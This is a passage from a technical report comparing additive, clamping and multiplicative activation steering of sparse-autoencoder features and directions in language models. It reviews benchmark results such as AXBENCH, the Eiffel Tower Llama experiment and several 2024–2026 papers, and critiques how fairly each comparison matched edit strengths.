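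Scaling cannot start this process by itself if the feature is silent on the whole prompt and the unsteered answer never activates it. The user can start it by mentioning the concept in the prompt, or an additive push on the first few tokens can make the model bring the concept up. Once the text contains related words, the feature may fire on them. Scaling then strengthens it there, and the model may write more such words. The values do not compound from token to token. With a factor of 3, a value of 8 on one token becomes 24, but on the next token the factor multiplies whatever value the text alone produces.

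The claim that scaling can keep a topic going in this way is inferred from the mechanism, and the closest experiments add vectors instead of scaling features. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) steers models towards a particular language by adding a vector built from SAE features at the last position of the prompt, with no steering at later tokens. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes an additive push that fades during the answer. On mathematics problems, this fading push produced step-by-step reasoning with correct answers, and steering with SAE features behaved much like appending a guiding token to the prompt.

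These results suggest that a model's output can continue in the steered direction after the steering has weakened. They don't show that the feature became active on the new text, or that scaling it would have helped. A direct test would add the feature's direction for the first ten tokens of an answer, then leave the feature alone in one run and scale it in another.

### Directions and neurons without an exact zero

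The zero-times-factor argument applies only where the value is exactly zero. For a dense direction, scaling multiplies the projection $p$, which almost never is:

$$x' = x + (k-1)\,p\,d$$

Scaling the projection changes the activation at practically every token, and it can move the activation away from the concept. For example, scaling a projection of −4 by 3 makes it −12. If the projection is 0.1, scaling by 3 adds only 0.2. Where the concept is weakest, scaling therefore either barely strengthens it or weakens it further.

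The result also depends on what counts as zero. Measuring the projection from a reference level $c$ instead of from the origin gives

$$p' = c + k\,(p - c)$$

In the example from the previous section, the average projection was 12 without the behaviour and 20 with it, and two prompts started at 9 and 15. Doubling gives these results:

| Reference level $c$ | Starting at 9 | Starting at 15 |
|---|---|---|
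| 0, the origin | 18 | 30 |
| 12, the average without the behaviour | 6 | 18 |
| 16, halfway between the averages | 2 | 14 |

The same factor raises the first prompt's projection by 9 or lowers it by 7, depending on the reference level. All three choices of reference level are defensible, so a paper that scales a dense direction has to specify which one it used. Addition doesn't have this problem, because adding 5 raises the projection by 5 whatever the reference level.

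Some methods scale individual entries of an activation, which can also be negative. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) replaces an entry $x_i$ with $x_i + \gamma_i x_i$, where $\gamma_i$ depends on how well the entry distinguishes positive from negative examples. The paper argues for scaling on the grounds that adding a constant doesn't account for how activations vary between inputs and can distort useful directions. But scaling preserves the entry's sign, so with $\gamma_i = 0.5$ an entry of −2 becomes −3. This helps if low values of that entry go with the desired behaviour, and hurts if high values do.

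The projection on a silent SAE feature's decoder direction can even be well above normal. Luo and colleagues found that after a feature fired, the projection stayed above its average over all tokens for a while, and for longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. On those later tokens, the encoder may output zero even though some of the signal remains. Scaling the feature's value would then do nothing, but scaling the projection would change the activation.

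For individual neurons, the effect of scaling depends on the activation function. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so scaling that output has no effect. Many language models instead use smooth functions such as GELU, which outputs about −0.16 for an input of −1, so scaling by 10 gives about −1.6. For an input of −3, the output is only about −0.004, and scaling by 10 gives about −0.04. Scaling an apparently inactive neuron of this type therefore produces a small push, usually in the opposite direction from the one the neuron gives when active. In many recent models, the neuron's output is also multiplied by a second factor that can be positive or negative, so the direction of that push varies from token to token.

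### Silent although the concept is present

When a feature is silent, the SAE has not detected the concept, but the concept may still be present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts resembling those on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to. Human raters confirmed that the texts on which features stayed silent resembled the original examples. Average sensitivity declined as the number of features in the SAE increased, in all seven variants tested. A larger SAE may offer a more precise feature for a concept, but scaling that feature is likely to miss more of the relevant tokens.

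A feature can miss instances of a concept because it is narrower than its label. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a feature which fires almost only on a concept but misses many instances of it probably represents a subcategory. If a feature labelled "dogs" actually detects golden retrievers, scaling it does nothing in a text about poodles.

Context can also silence a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that are active for a noun but go silent when the prompt adds compatible adjectives. It separates those with raw scores near zero from those with strongly negative scores. This matters for steering because a lower threshold might recover some of the features near zero but would not recover the strongly negative ones. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token inevitably silence some, because every feature that switches on displaces another.

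Wu and colleagues tested how well SAE features detect concepts in labelled texts and found that they were not competitive with simpler methods such as difference-in-means. Inaccurate feature labels may explain some of this, since a feature looks like a poor detector when its description is wrong. In either case, someone who chooses a feature by its label may find that it is inactive on text containing the labelled concept, so scaling it has no effect there.

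Scaling works only if the feature fires in the right places and has the right effect on the output. A feature often has one of these properties without the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is high if the feature fires most strongly on those tokens, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write them. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones.

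One feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair and had an output score of 0.81, but its input score was 0. The tokens on which it fired most strongly included none of the hair-related words it promoted. Adding its direction can still work because addition does not depend on where the feature fires. Scaling would change only the positions where it already fires, perhaps just before the model was going to write "hair" anyway.

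A feature can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the best AI agent scored 93 out of 100 at finding features that separate texts about a concept from other texts, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31, against 58 for the experts' features. The steering tests used addition. Scaling such a feature would multiply a large activation in relevant text, but it would still push along the same direction, which steers poorly.

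### When doing nothing is useful

A user may want an edit that leaves unrelated text alone. For example, someone who wants a model to be more careful about drug doses has no reason to change its answers about cake recipes. Adding to a feature changes the model's activations on every token of both kinds of answer. Scaling the feature leaves a recipe unchanged if the feature is silent throughout. Multiplying by zero, which is used to remove a concept, is selective in the same way.

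The vision method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) relies on this property. It runs an image's representation through an SAE, multiplies only the active features, adds the resulting change back at a chosen strength, and then restores the representation's original length. The method is used to classify images, so adding a concept that the image does not contain would be a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplication, in a language model, hoping that amplifying only an existing signal would damage general performance less than clamping. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test still fell sharply at large factors.

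How well scaling leaves unrelated text unchanged depends on the feature's false positives as well as its misses. If a drug-dose feature fires weakly on "two teaspoons of baking powder", scaling will strengthen it there. The increase is proportional to the feature's value, so with a factor of 10, a false positive of 0.5 gains 4.5 units, while a genuine value of 6 gains 54. High values are usually better evidence that a concept is present, as they were for the Arabic script feature, so scaling usually adds the most where the SAE is most likely to be right.

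## Direct comparisons for putting a new concept into a model's answers

Suppose someone wants a model to bring up baseball whatever the user asks about. If the user asks about tax law, the baseball feature is probably inactive on every token of the prompt, so scaling does nothing, while adding, clamping and floor clamping all have the same effect. An experiment that chooses strengths fairly should therefore find those three about equally good, at least until the model starts writing about baseball. But in the main experiment on this question, clamping scored about half as well as adding.

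### The AXBENCH results

Wu and colleagues compared the three edits on their benchmark, AXBENCH, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept has an SAE feature that should represent it. The prompts are general instructions from the Alpaca-Eval dataset, such as "What are places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama?" Most have nothing to do with the concept, so the steering has to put the concept into an answer where it would not otherwise appear.

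For each concept, they sampled ten instructions and generated answers at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength, and the other five to score the method. A language model, GPT-4o mini, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

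$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same scoring. When they clamped a feature for China, the model answered the question about Montgomery with a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. This answer got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

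| Edit | Average score in AXBENCH |
|---|---|
| Adding | 0.165 |
| Clamping | 0.088 |
| Floor clamping | 0.090 |

For comparison, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept averaged 0.894. A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 percent of the answers scored above 0. For clamping, at most 8.8 percent did. The edits being compared therefore rarely worked. Some of the zeros are probably the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that got 0 although they were clearly related to the concept, such as one in which a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Such mistakes lower the scores of all three edits, so they don't explain why clamping did worse.

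The difference between the methods is smaller in the win rates than in the averages. Compared concept by concept, clamping had a win rate of 41.6 percent against adding. Wu and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so adding's share of outright wins was about 17 percentage points higher than clamping's. At layer 31 of the 9B model, clamping's win rate was 49.2 percent, so adding won on only about 8 more of the 500 concepts than clamping did. Ties are probably common, because two methods that both fail on all five test instructions tie at zero. A win rate near 50 percent can therefore mean that neither method worked on most concepts.

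### Why clamping should have scored about the same

Clamping and adding differ only once the feature becomes active, and the difference is unlikely to halve the score. With a target of four times the feature's maximum, a clamp adds at least three quarters as much as adding does. The difference is larger at lower targets, but by the time it arises, the answer usually contains something related to the concept.

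A more plausible explanation is an error in the edit itself. Wu and colleagues' printed clamping formula omits the activation function. If their code followed it, the edit was too large wherever the feature was inactive and had a negative raw score. The table shows what would happen on a token with a raw score of −30, for a feature with a maximum of 20.

| Strength, as a multiple of the maximum | Target | Added by a correct clamp | Added if the code subtracts the raw score |
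|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,030 |

In this example, even the weakest setting adds 38 units, almost twice the feature's maximum. If the best strength for the feature were 20 units, a user could reach it by adding but not by clamping. The error would also explain why Wu and colleagues found that very small clamping strengths act like large ones. Floor clamping would have the same error, which is consistent with its low score.

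This explanation is an inference, and the printed formula may be shorthand for correct code. Stanford NLP's *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, a tutorial for the software library that AXBENCH uses, includes code that applies the JumpReLU threshold correctly, but that code only reads features without clamping them. Other errors could produce the same pattern. For example, code that computed the reconstruction error from thresholded values but decoded unthresholded ones would add an unwanted vector at every strength, including the smallest. Comparing clamping with adding on a token where the feature is inactive would settle the matter, because clamping the feature to 5 and adding 5 units of its direction should give identical activations there.

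Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments provide some indirect evidence. Their clamping formula does include the activation function. As a baseline, they clamped 100 randomly chosen features, using the labels from Neuronpedia, and they describe the results as largely consistent with AXBENCH's SAE scores, which come from adding. If clamping were inherently half as good as adding, this baseline should have scored lower. The comparison is loose because they edited different layers of Gemma-2-9B (17 and 32) from those in AXBENCH and tuned the strength on more instructions.

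### The Eiffel Tower feature

A smaller test had the opposite result. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15. The test followed AXBENCH's scoring but used a different language model as the judge.

Louapre first tuned the strength for adding the feature. Strengths below 5 had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower more and more, but its answers became less fluent and followed the instructions less well. At higher strengths, it produced repetitive text such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, about 1.8 times the feature's recorded maximum of 4.77. In a larger test with 400 prompts, adding 8.5 gave average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The average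 overall score was 0.44, against 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower.

Compared with adding the feature, clamping it to 8.5 increased the concept rating and the share of answers containing the word "Eiffel", without making the other ratings worse. Louapre chose 8.5 because it was the best strength for adding, so any bias in the test favoured adding. Clamping at a strength tuned for clamping should do at least as well.

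One of Louapre's two possible explanations is that adding pushes the feature too far on tokens where it is already active. This fits the algebra, because the two edits differ only on those tokens. Where the feature has its maximum value of 4.77, adding 8.5 raises it to about 13.3, whereas the clamp adds only 3.7. In the strongest examples on Neuronpedia, the feature peaks on the last piece of the word "Eiffel", so the edits probably differ most when the model has just written the name. The improvement from clamping was in the concept rating, though a gentler push at that point might be expected to make the text more fluent.

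The other explanation, which Louapre presents as a hypothesis that needs further investigation, is that the model has "suppressor" features that counteract the steering, and that clamping overcomes them. An ordinary SAE clamp could not do this by steering more strongly than adding does, because the feature's value before the edit is never negative. Clamping it to 8.5 therefore adds at most 8.5, while adding applies the full 8.5 at every token. A clamp on the projection could steer more strongly, since it would add more than 8.5 wherever the projection was negative.

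The 400 prompts give a fairly precise average for this one feature but don't show how other features would behave. AXBENCH has the opposite weakness, with 500 concepts in each setting but only five test instructions per concept. Bao and colleagues found no essential difference between adding and clamping in their experiments with trained vectors. Together, the direct comparisons don't support a general preference for either form.

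Louapre's sweep also shows how much a comparison can depend on which strengths are tested. The effect set in at a strength of about 7 to 9, and the best strength varied with the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model gave a good answer at a strength of 8, describing itself as a large metal structure, but produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. AXBENCH's clamping targets increase by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so a useful range as narrow as 7 to 9 could fall between two neighbouring targets. This would put clamping at a disadvantage if the strengths for adding were closer together.

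The feature's maximum is also an unreliable unit of strength. Anthropic's researchers used values of 5 to 10 times the maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but Louapre almost always got gibberish above 20 and could not explain the discrepancy. It may arise because features differ in how large their maximum is relative to the whole activation. At layer 15 of this Llama model, activations typically have a length of about 15, so the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is a third of that length, and ten times the maximum is more than three times the length. For a feature whose maximum is only a twentieth of the activation's length, ten times the maximum would be half the length, which is close to the ratio that worked best for the Eiffel Tower.

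### How much depends on the choice of feature

The low scores in AXBENCH could be due more to the features than to the edits. Wu and colleagues tried selecting features by how well they detected the concept in labelled texts. Adding these features gave an average score of 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for the original features.

Arad and colleagues instead selected features by output score, their measure of a feature's effect on what the model writes. To compute it, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Among the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and calculate

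$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with the edit minus its value without the edit. For a neutral prompt, the value without the edit is close to zero, so one pass through the model per feature is enough. The method doesn't require any examples of the concept.

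A feature in layer 8 of one of their models shows why a good detector can be useless for steering. It fires strongly on the word "primary", but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no visible effect on the topic. At a high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Clamping such a feature would probably not help, because its direction seems to encode that the word has just appeared, not that the model should write it.

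Arad and colleagues steered by adding. They tested their selection method on the AXBENCH concepts for Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below various thresholds:

| Features used for adding | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AXBENCH's published result, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
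| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues, but much of it didn't come from selecting features. At layer 31, they scored 0.387 before discarding any features, compared with 0.140 for Wu and colleagues, and that difference is three quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, most of the gain did come from selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that their higher starting scores may reflect a different sample of instructions or unstable ratings from the judge. The two tests of adding on the same benchmark differed by 0.10 at layer 20 and 0.25 at layer 31, while the gap between adding and clamping in AXBENCH is only 0.077. Comparing an additive score from one paper with a clamping score from another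 therefore can't show which form is better unless the difference is very large.

Each concept in AXBENCH comes with a single feature, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test. In a separate random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent. The scores in the last rows of the table are averages over the remaining concepts, which may be easier than the full 500. This makes the comparison with methods tested on every concept less fair. It is less of a problem for a user, since an output score shows in advance which features are worth trying.

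Jørgensen and Hansen got good results with clamping. They thought the automatically generated feature labels on Neuronpedia might be wrong, so they made their own from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matched feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at every strength. They repeatedly chose the best strength on 15 instructions and scored it on the other five.

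Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, as a reference. In their chart of results, clamping is about level with LoRA for several of the eleven Stack Exchange sites they used, though still behind prompting. This is far better than in AXBENCH, where clamping averaged 0.088, while LoRA scored 0.602 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.580 at layer 31. Clamping can therefore clearly put a new concept into a model's answers.

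The higher score doesn't show that clamping is better than adding, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not steer the same features by adding. They also changed the concepts, the labels, the layers and the number of instructions used for tuning. Prompting also improved when they switched to Stack Exchange tags, possibly because a simple label such as "baseball" is easier for the model to understand. So part of the higher score probably comes from easier concepts, and another part seems to come from more accurate labels. On the concept rating alone, clamping almost matched prompting, but a clear gap remained for the Neuronpedia labels.

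Jørgensen and Hansen also point to their separate tuning for each feature. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept too, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AXBENCH as using one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues had less data for the choice, only five instructions. When most answers score zero, it is easy to choose the wrong strength from five instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered well even when they chose them only by what the features detected. Requiring a high output score as well made only a modest difference. A similar approach failed in AXBENCH. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search many features and tags and keep the best matches. Their success also depended on the model or its SAEs. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well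 with features from Llama Scope, although Louapre had some success with a different set of SAEs for the same model.

Adding reached 0.546 and 0.470 with well-chosen features, and clamping came close to 0.6 with a different selection. Given how much scores vary between experiments, these results are similar. If steering fails at every reasonable strength, it is probably better to try another feature before switching between adding and clamping.

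### Types of concept and the missing test of scaling

AXBENCH's concepts come from ordinary text, code and mathematics, but Wu and colleagues do not break down the comparison of adding and clamping by type of concept, so the average could hide differences. A feature for a landmark is inactive in most answers, so adding and clamping should nearly always make the same change. But a feature for code syntax might fire on many tokens of any answer that contains code, and clamping would then replace its varying values with a constant. The good results for clamping come from topics such as baseball and from one landmark, so they are weak evidence of how well it works for writing styles, kinds of reasoning or code.

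AXBENCH also did not test scaling, which would probably have scored close to zero. If the baseball feature is inactive, scaling it by any factor leaves the answer about Montgomery unchanged. That answer doesn't mention baseball, so it scores 0 for the concept and 0 overall. A useful test of scaling therefore needs prompts on which the feature is already active.

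## Comparisons of adding and scaling where the signal is already present

When a feature is already active, or the direction is dense, adding and scaling can both strengthen the signal. Adding increases it by the same amount at every token, whereas scaling increases it most where it is already strongest.

Adding is harder to compare fairly with scaling than with clamping. The constant used in adding and the target used in clamping are both amounts of the feature, but the factor used in scaling is a pure number. Either adding or scaling can therefore do better in an experiment just because its strength was better chosen.

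### Matching the size of the edits

Suppose a feature has the value 10 on one token in every 100 and is silent on the rest. An experimenter adds 5 at every token and wants to compare this with an equally large scaling. The right factor depends on what "equally large" means:

| What the two edits have in common | Factor | Active token after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| The change on the active token | 1.5 | 15 |
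| The root-mean-square change over all tokens | 6 | 60 |
| The average change over all tokens | 51 | 510 |

All three definitions are defensible, but the last gives a factor 34 times as large as the first. The definitions usually differ less for dense directions. For example, if the projections range from 15 to 25 with an average of 20, the last two both give a factor of about 1.25.

An alternative is to match the edits by the harm they do. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) does this for additive vectors in Gemma-2-2B, choosing each vector's strength so that the model's cross-entropy rises by 0.5. The same rule could match an added constant with a scaling factor, but only on text that contains the concept. On text where the feature is inactive, scaling leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so no factor would produce the required rise.

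Restoring the activation's original length after adding or scaling would remove any difference in length between the two results. *Beyond Interpretability* does this after scaling an image's active features. The two edits could still turn the activation by different angles, so matching the lengths alone would not make them equally strong.

### Spatial reasoning in vision-language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tried both adding and scaling on the same direction. They wanted to know whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations when they reason about text alone. They computed the direction as the difference between a model's average representations of text and of images. They then set the activations' projection onto this direction to zero while the model answered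 text-only questions. This damaged spatial reasoning much more than formal logic, so they also tested whether strengthening the projection would improve spatial reasoning.

The comparison used Chameleon-7B, which represents text and images with one shared vocabulary of tokens, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives image features from a separate encoder. Each model answered 150 questions from a spatial task and 150 from a control task. Chameleon's spatial task was to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and its control task was to evaluate logical expressions. Qwen's spatial task was about arrangements of coloured objects, and its control task was to work out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims.

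Scaling with strength $\beta$ multiplies the projection by $1 + \beta$, and adding with strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ units of the direction. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Zhang and colleagues edited the first eight layers of Chameleon and the first nine of Qwen.

| Model and edit | $\beta$ | Spatial task | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, accuracy without an edit | | 37.3% | 35.3% |
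| Set the projection to zero | | −22.0 | −2.0 |
| Scale | 0.3 | −15.3 | +0.7 |
| Scale | 0.5 | −30.7 | −14.0 |
| Scale | 1.0 | −37.3 | −35.3 |
| Add | 0.3 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Add | 0.5 | −24.0 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy without an edit | | 81.3% | 44.0% |
| Set the projection to zero | | −28.7 | +1.3 |
| Scale | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Scale | 0.3 | +3.3 | −2.0 |
| Scale | 0.5 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Scale | 1.0 | −67.3 | −44.0 |

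Scaling improved spatial reasoning only in Qwen, by at most 3.3 points, or five questions out of 150. Even if five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, chance alone would make all five changes go the same way one time in 16. Zhang and colleagues report no results for adding at these layers of Qwen, so the only gains from scaling cannot be compared with adding.

Adding and scaling were both tested only at layer 8 of Qwen, with 247 questions per task. Setting the projection to zero there lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 75.7 points. Scaling with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.5, or adding between 0.5 and 10 units, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points (three questions).

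Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the signal at or near its capacity, so amplifying it brings no further gain. They also suggest that the useful signal lies in how the projections already vary from token to token, rather than in a uniform offset. The results at layer 8 fit the first suggestion, but the evidence for the second is weak.

In Chameleon, adding 0.5 lowered the score on the spatial task by 24.0 points and on the control by 9.3. Scaling did less damage at 0.3 and more at 0.5. Interpolation between those two settings gives a drop of about 7.6 points on the control when scaling lowers the spatial score by 24.0, which differs from 9.3 by two or three questions. Adding a uniform offset was therefore about as selective as scaling when both did equal damage to spatial reasoning.

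We also can't tell whether the pattern or the average level matters more by setting the projection to zero, because that removes both. To separate them, we could clamp every token's projection to the average, which would remove only the pattern, and in another run subtract the average from every token's projection, which would remove only the level. If subtracting the average caused most of the damage, the level would matter more than the pattern.

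The strengths were also far from matched. At layer 5 of Chameleon, the projections have a standard deviation of 8.17, so their root mean square is at least 8.17. Scaling with $\beta = 0.3$ therefore changes the projection by a root mean square of at least 2.45 units, whereas adding 0.3 changes it by 0.3 if we take the printed formula literally.

Editing several layers in a row widens the gap further. Chameleon's direction is the same in every layer, so scaling by 1.3 at eight successive layers multiplies whatever was present at the first one by $1.3^8$, or about 8, and scaling by 2 multiplies it by 256. Adding 0.3 eight times adds only 2.4 units. These figures are rough because the layers also write to this direction themselves. The nominal doubling at $\beta = 1$ was therefore probably a very large edit, which may be why both of Chameleon's scores fell to zero. That result is weak evidence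 about the effect of doubling a signal once.

### Scaling selected entries and neurons

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* contains a more direct test of scaling against adding. Its method, AUSteer, scales at most 100 individual entries of a model's activations. To choose them, it runs the model on up to 1,000 pairs of texts, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. For each entry, it calculates the share of pairs in which the entry is higher with the correct answer and the share in which it is lower. It then steers the entries with the most consistent differences.

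The method adds $\gamma_i x_i$ to each selected entry $x_i$. If $r_i$ is the larger of the two shares and $\alpha$ is an overall strength, then

$$\gamma_i = \alpha\, r_i \ \text{ if the entry is usually higher}, \qquad \gamma_i = -\alpha\, r_i \ \text{ if it is usually lower}$$

The paper's main test used five benchmarks of common sense and arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracy of Gemma 2 9B with the full method and with one part of it changed.

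| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21% |
| Full method | 83.96% |
| Same factor strength for all selected entries | 83.04% |
| Add a constant to each selected entry | 82.05% |
| Scale randomly chosen entries | 79.08% |

The constant was the average difference between the entry's values on the positive and negative texts. Adding it achieved two thirds of the improvement from scaling. Choosing the entries at random reduced the improvement much more than replacing scaling with adding did, so the choice of entries mattered more than the form of the edit. In a separate test with Llama 2 7B on one benchmark, scaling fewer than 100 entries raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.8 percent, but scaling 1,000 brought no improvement.

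Scaling's remaining advantage of 1.91 points over adding may come from the size of the edit. The paper does not describe any attempt to match the sizes of the two edits. The best values of $\alpha$ in its main experiments ranged from 8 to 100. With $\alpha = 50$ and $r_i = 0.8$, scaling multiplies an entry by 41, which adds 40 times its original value. Adding uses the average difference between two texts that share the same question, which is probably much smaller. A fair test would have to try a range of multiples of that difference, as the paper did for values of $\alpha$.

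These large strengths also undermine one of the paper's arguments for scaling, that it preserves an entry's sign. It does when $\gamma_i$ is positive, but when $\gamma_i$ is negative, the factor is $1 - \alpha r_i$, which is −39 in the same example. At every best value of $\alpha$ in the paper, the method reverses the sign of the entries that are usually lower with the correct answer. If such an entry is already negative, the edit makes it strongly positive, which is the wrong direction.

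Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, appear at first to offer a much larger comparison. They studied how language models fall into repeating themselves, using 23 models from four families. For each model, they selected a few dozen neurons associated with repetition and changed them in two ways, which they call multiplicative and additive. Multiplicative steering multiplies each neuron's activation by $1 + \alpha$. Additive steering uses the rule

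$$x' = x + \alpha\,P(x - \mu)$$

where $x$ holds the activations of the selected neurons, $\mu$ holds their averages, and $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the main directions in which they vary.

The second rule adds an amount that depends on the current activation, so it isn't additive steering in the sense used here. With a single direction, it measures the projection from the average instead of from zero and scales it by $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$, it triples every token's distance from the average, so tokens below the average move further down. At $\alpha = -1$, it moves every token to the average.

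Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 and measured how often the models repeated themselves. Over this range, the repetition rate rose in all 23 models with both rules, by an average of 0.029 with the first and 0.119 with the second. The largest increase was in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 0.322 to 0.840 with the second rule.

The fourfold difference doesn't show which rule is better, because the two strengths have different units, as Wang and colleagues warn, and the rules acted on different sets of neurons. They selected one set by how active the neurons were and the other by how much the neurons contributed to their layer's output. The median change in perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, was similar for both rules (0.22 and 0.24). This makes it less likely that the second rule did better by damaging the text more, but it doesn't separate the effect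 of the rule from the effect of the choice of neurons.

### Learned factors and learned vectors

An older paper, *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024), trained both scaling and adding the same way, by gradient descent. It used small GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. The training learned either many factors or many vectors, each applied to one layer's output at one token of the prompt. A factor multiplies the whole activation there, not a single feature, and a vector is added to it.

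One task gives the model a false statement and then a question. For example, the model reads "The capital of Germany is Paris" and is then asked for the capital of Germany. Applying an edit in one direction should make the model prefer Berlin, and reversing the edit should make it prefer Paris. Training rewarded edits that did this, left the probabilities of other words unchanged, and used few nonzero numbers.

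Stoehr and colleagues trained many edits with different weights on these three goals. They then looked for the best trade-offs, the edits that no other edit beat on one goal without doing worse on the other. When they compared success at switching the answer with the effect on other words, about half of the best trade-offs came from factors and half from vectors. When they compared success with the number of nonzero values in the edit, about 85 percent came from factors. The second result follows partly from the measure, because a factor is one number and a vector is hundreds or more. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, editing one place in each layer at every token takes 912 factors or about 1.46 million vector entries.

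With one common choice of training settings in GPT-2 Small, adding switched the answer more reliably than scaling did. In the table, a score of 0 means the intended answer always won, and lower scores mean larger failures.

| Learned edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Factors that depend on the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

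The experiment used the same training data, goals and places for vectors and factors, but the number of learned values differed. Vectors can also supply a direction that is missing from all the activations, whereas factors can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contains. Factors still worked, which suggests that both answers were already represented in the prompt's activations. This is likely when the model has learned the right capital and the wrong one has just appeared in the prompt.

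Stoehr and colleagues closed most of the gap by letting each factor depend on the activation. They learned a list of weights $g$ for each layer, rescaled the activation to length 1, and computed the factor from the dot product of the two. This version also works on prompts of any length because it uses the same weights for every token, whereas the ordinary factors and vectors are tied to fixed token positions.

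### Letting the context set the strength

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, apply the same idea to adding a direction. Instead of a constant, their method adds an amount that it computes from the current activation:

$$x' = x + (c \cdot x + b)\,d$$

Here $d$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and training chooses the weights $c$ and the constant $b$ separately for each layer. Three of the four edits in this report are special cases of this rule when they act on a projection:

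| Weights $c$ | Constant $b$ | Resulting edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | Add $a$ |
| $(k-1)\,d$ | 0 | Scale the projection by $k$ |
| $-d$ | $t$ | Clamp the projection to $t$ |

Training can produce any of these forms or something between them. It can also make the amount of steering depend on other directions in the activation, which none of the simple forms can do. In one example, the method used a single direction in each layer to make the sentiment more positive in one field of a structured answer and more negative in another. Adding a constant would have pushed both fields the same way.

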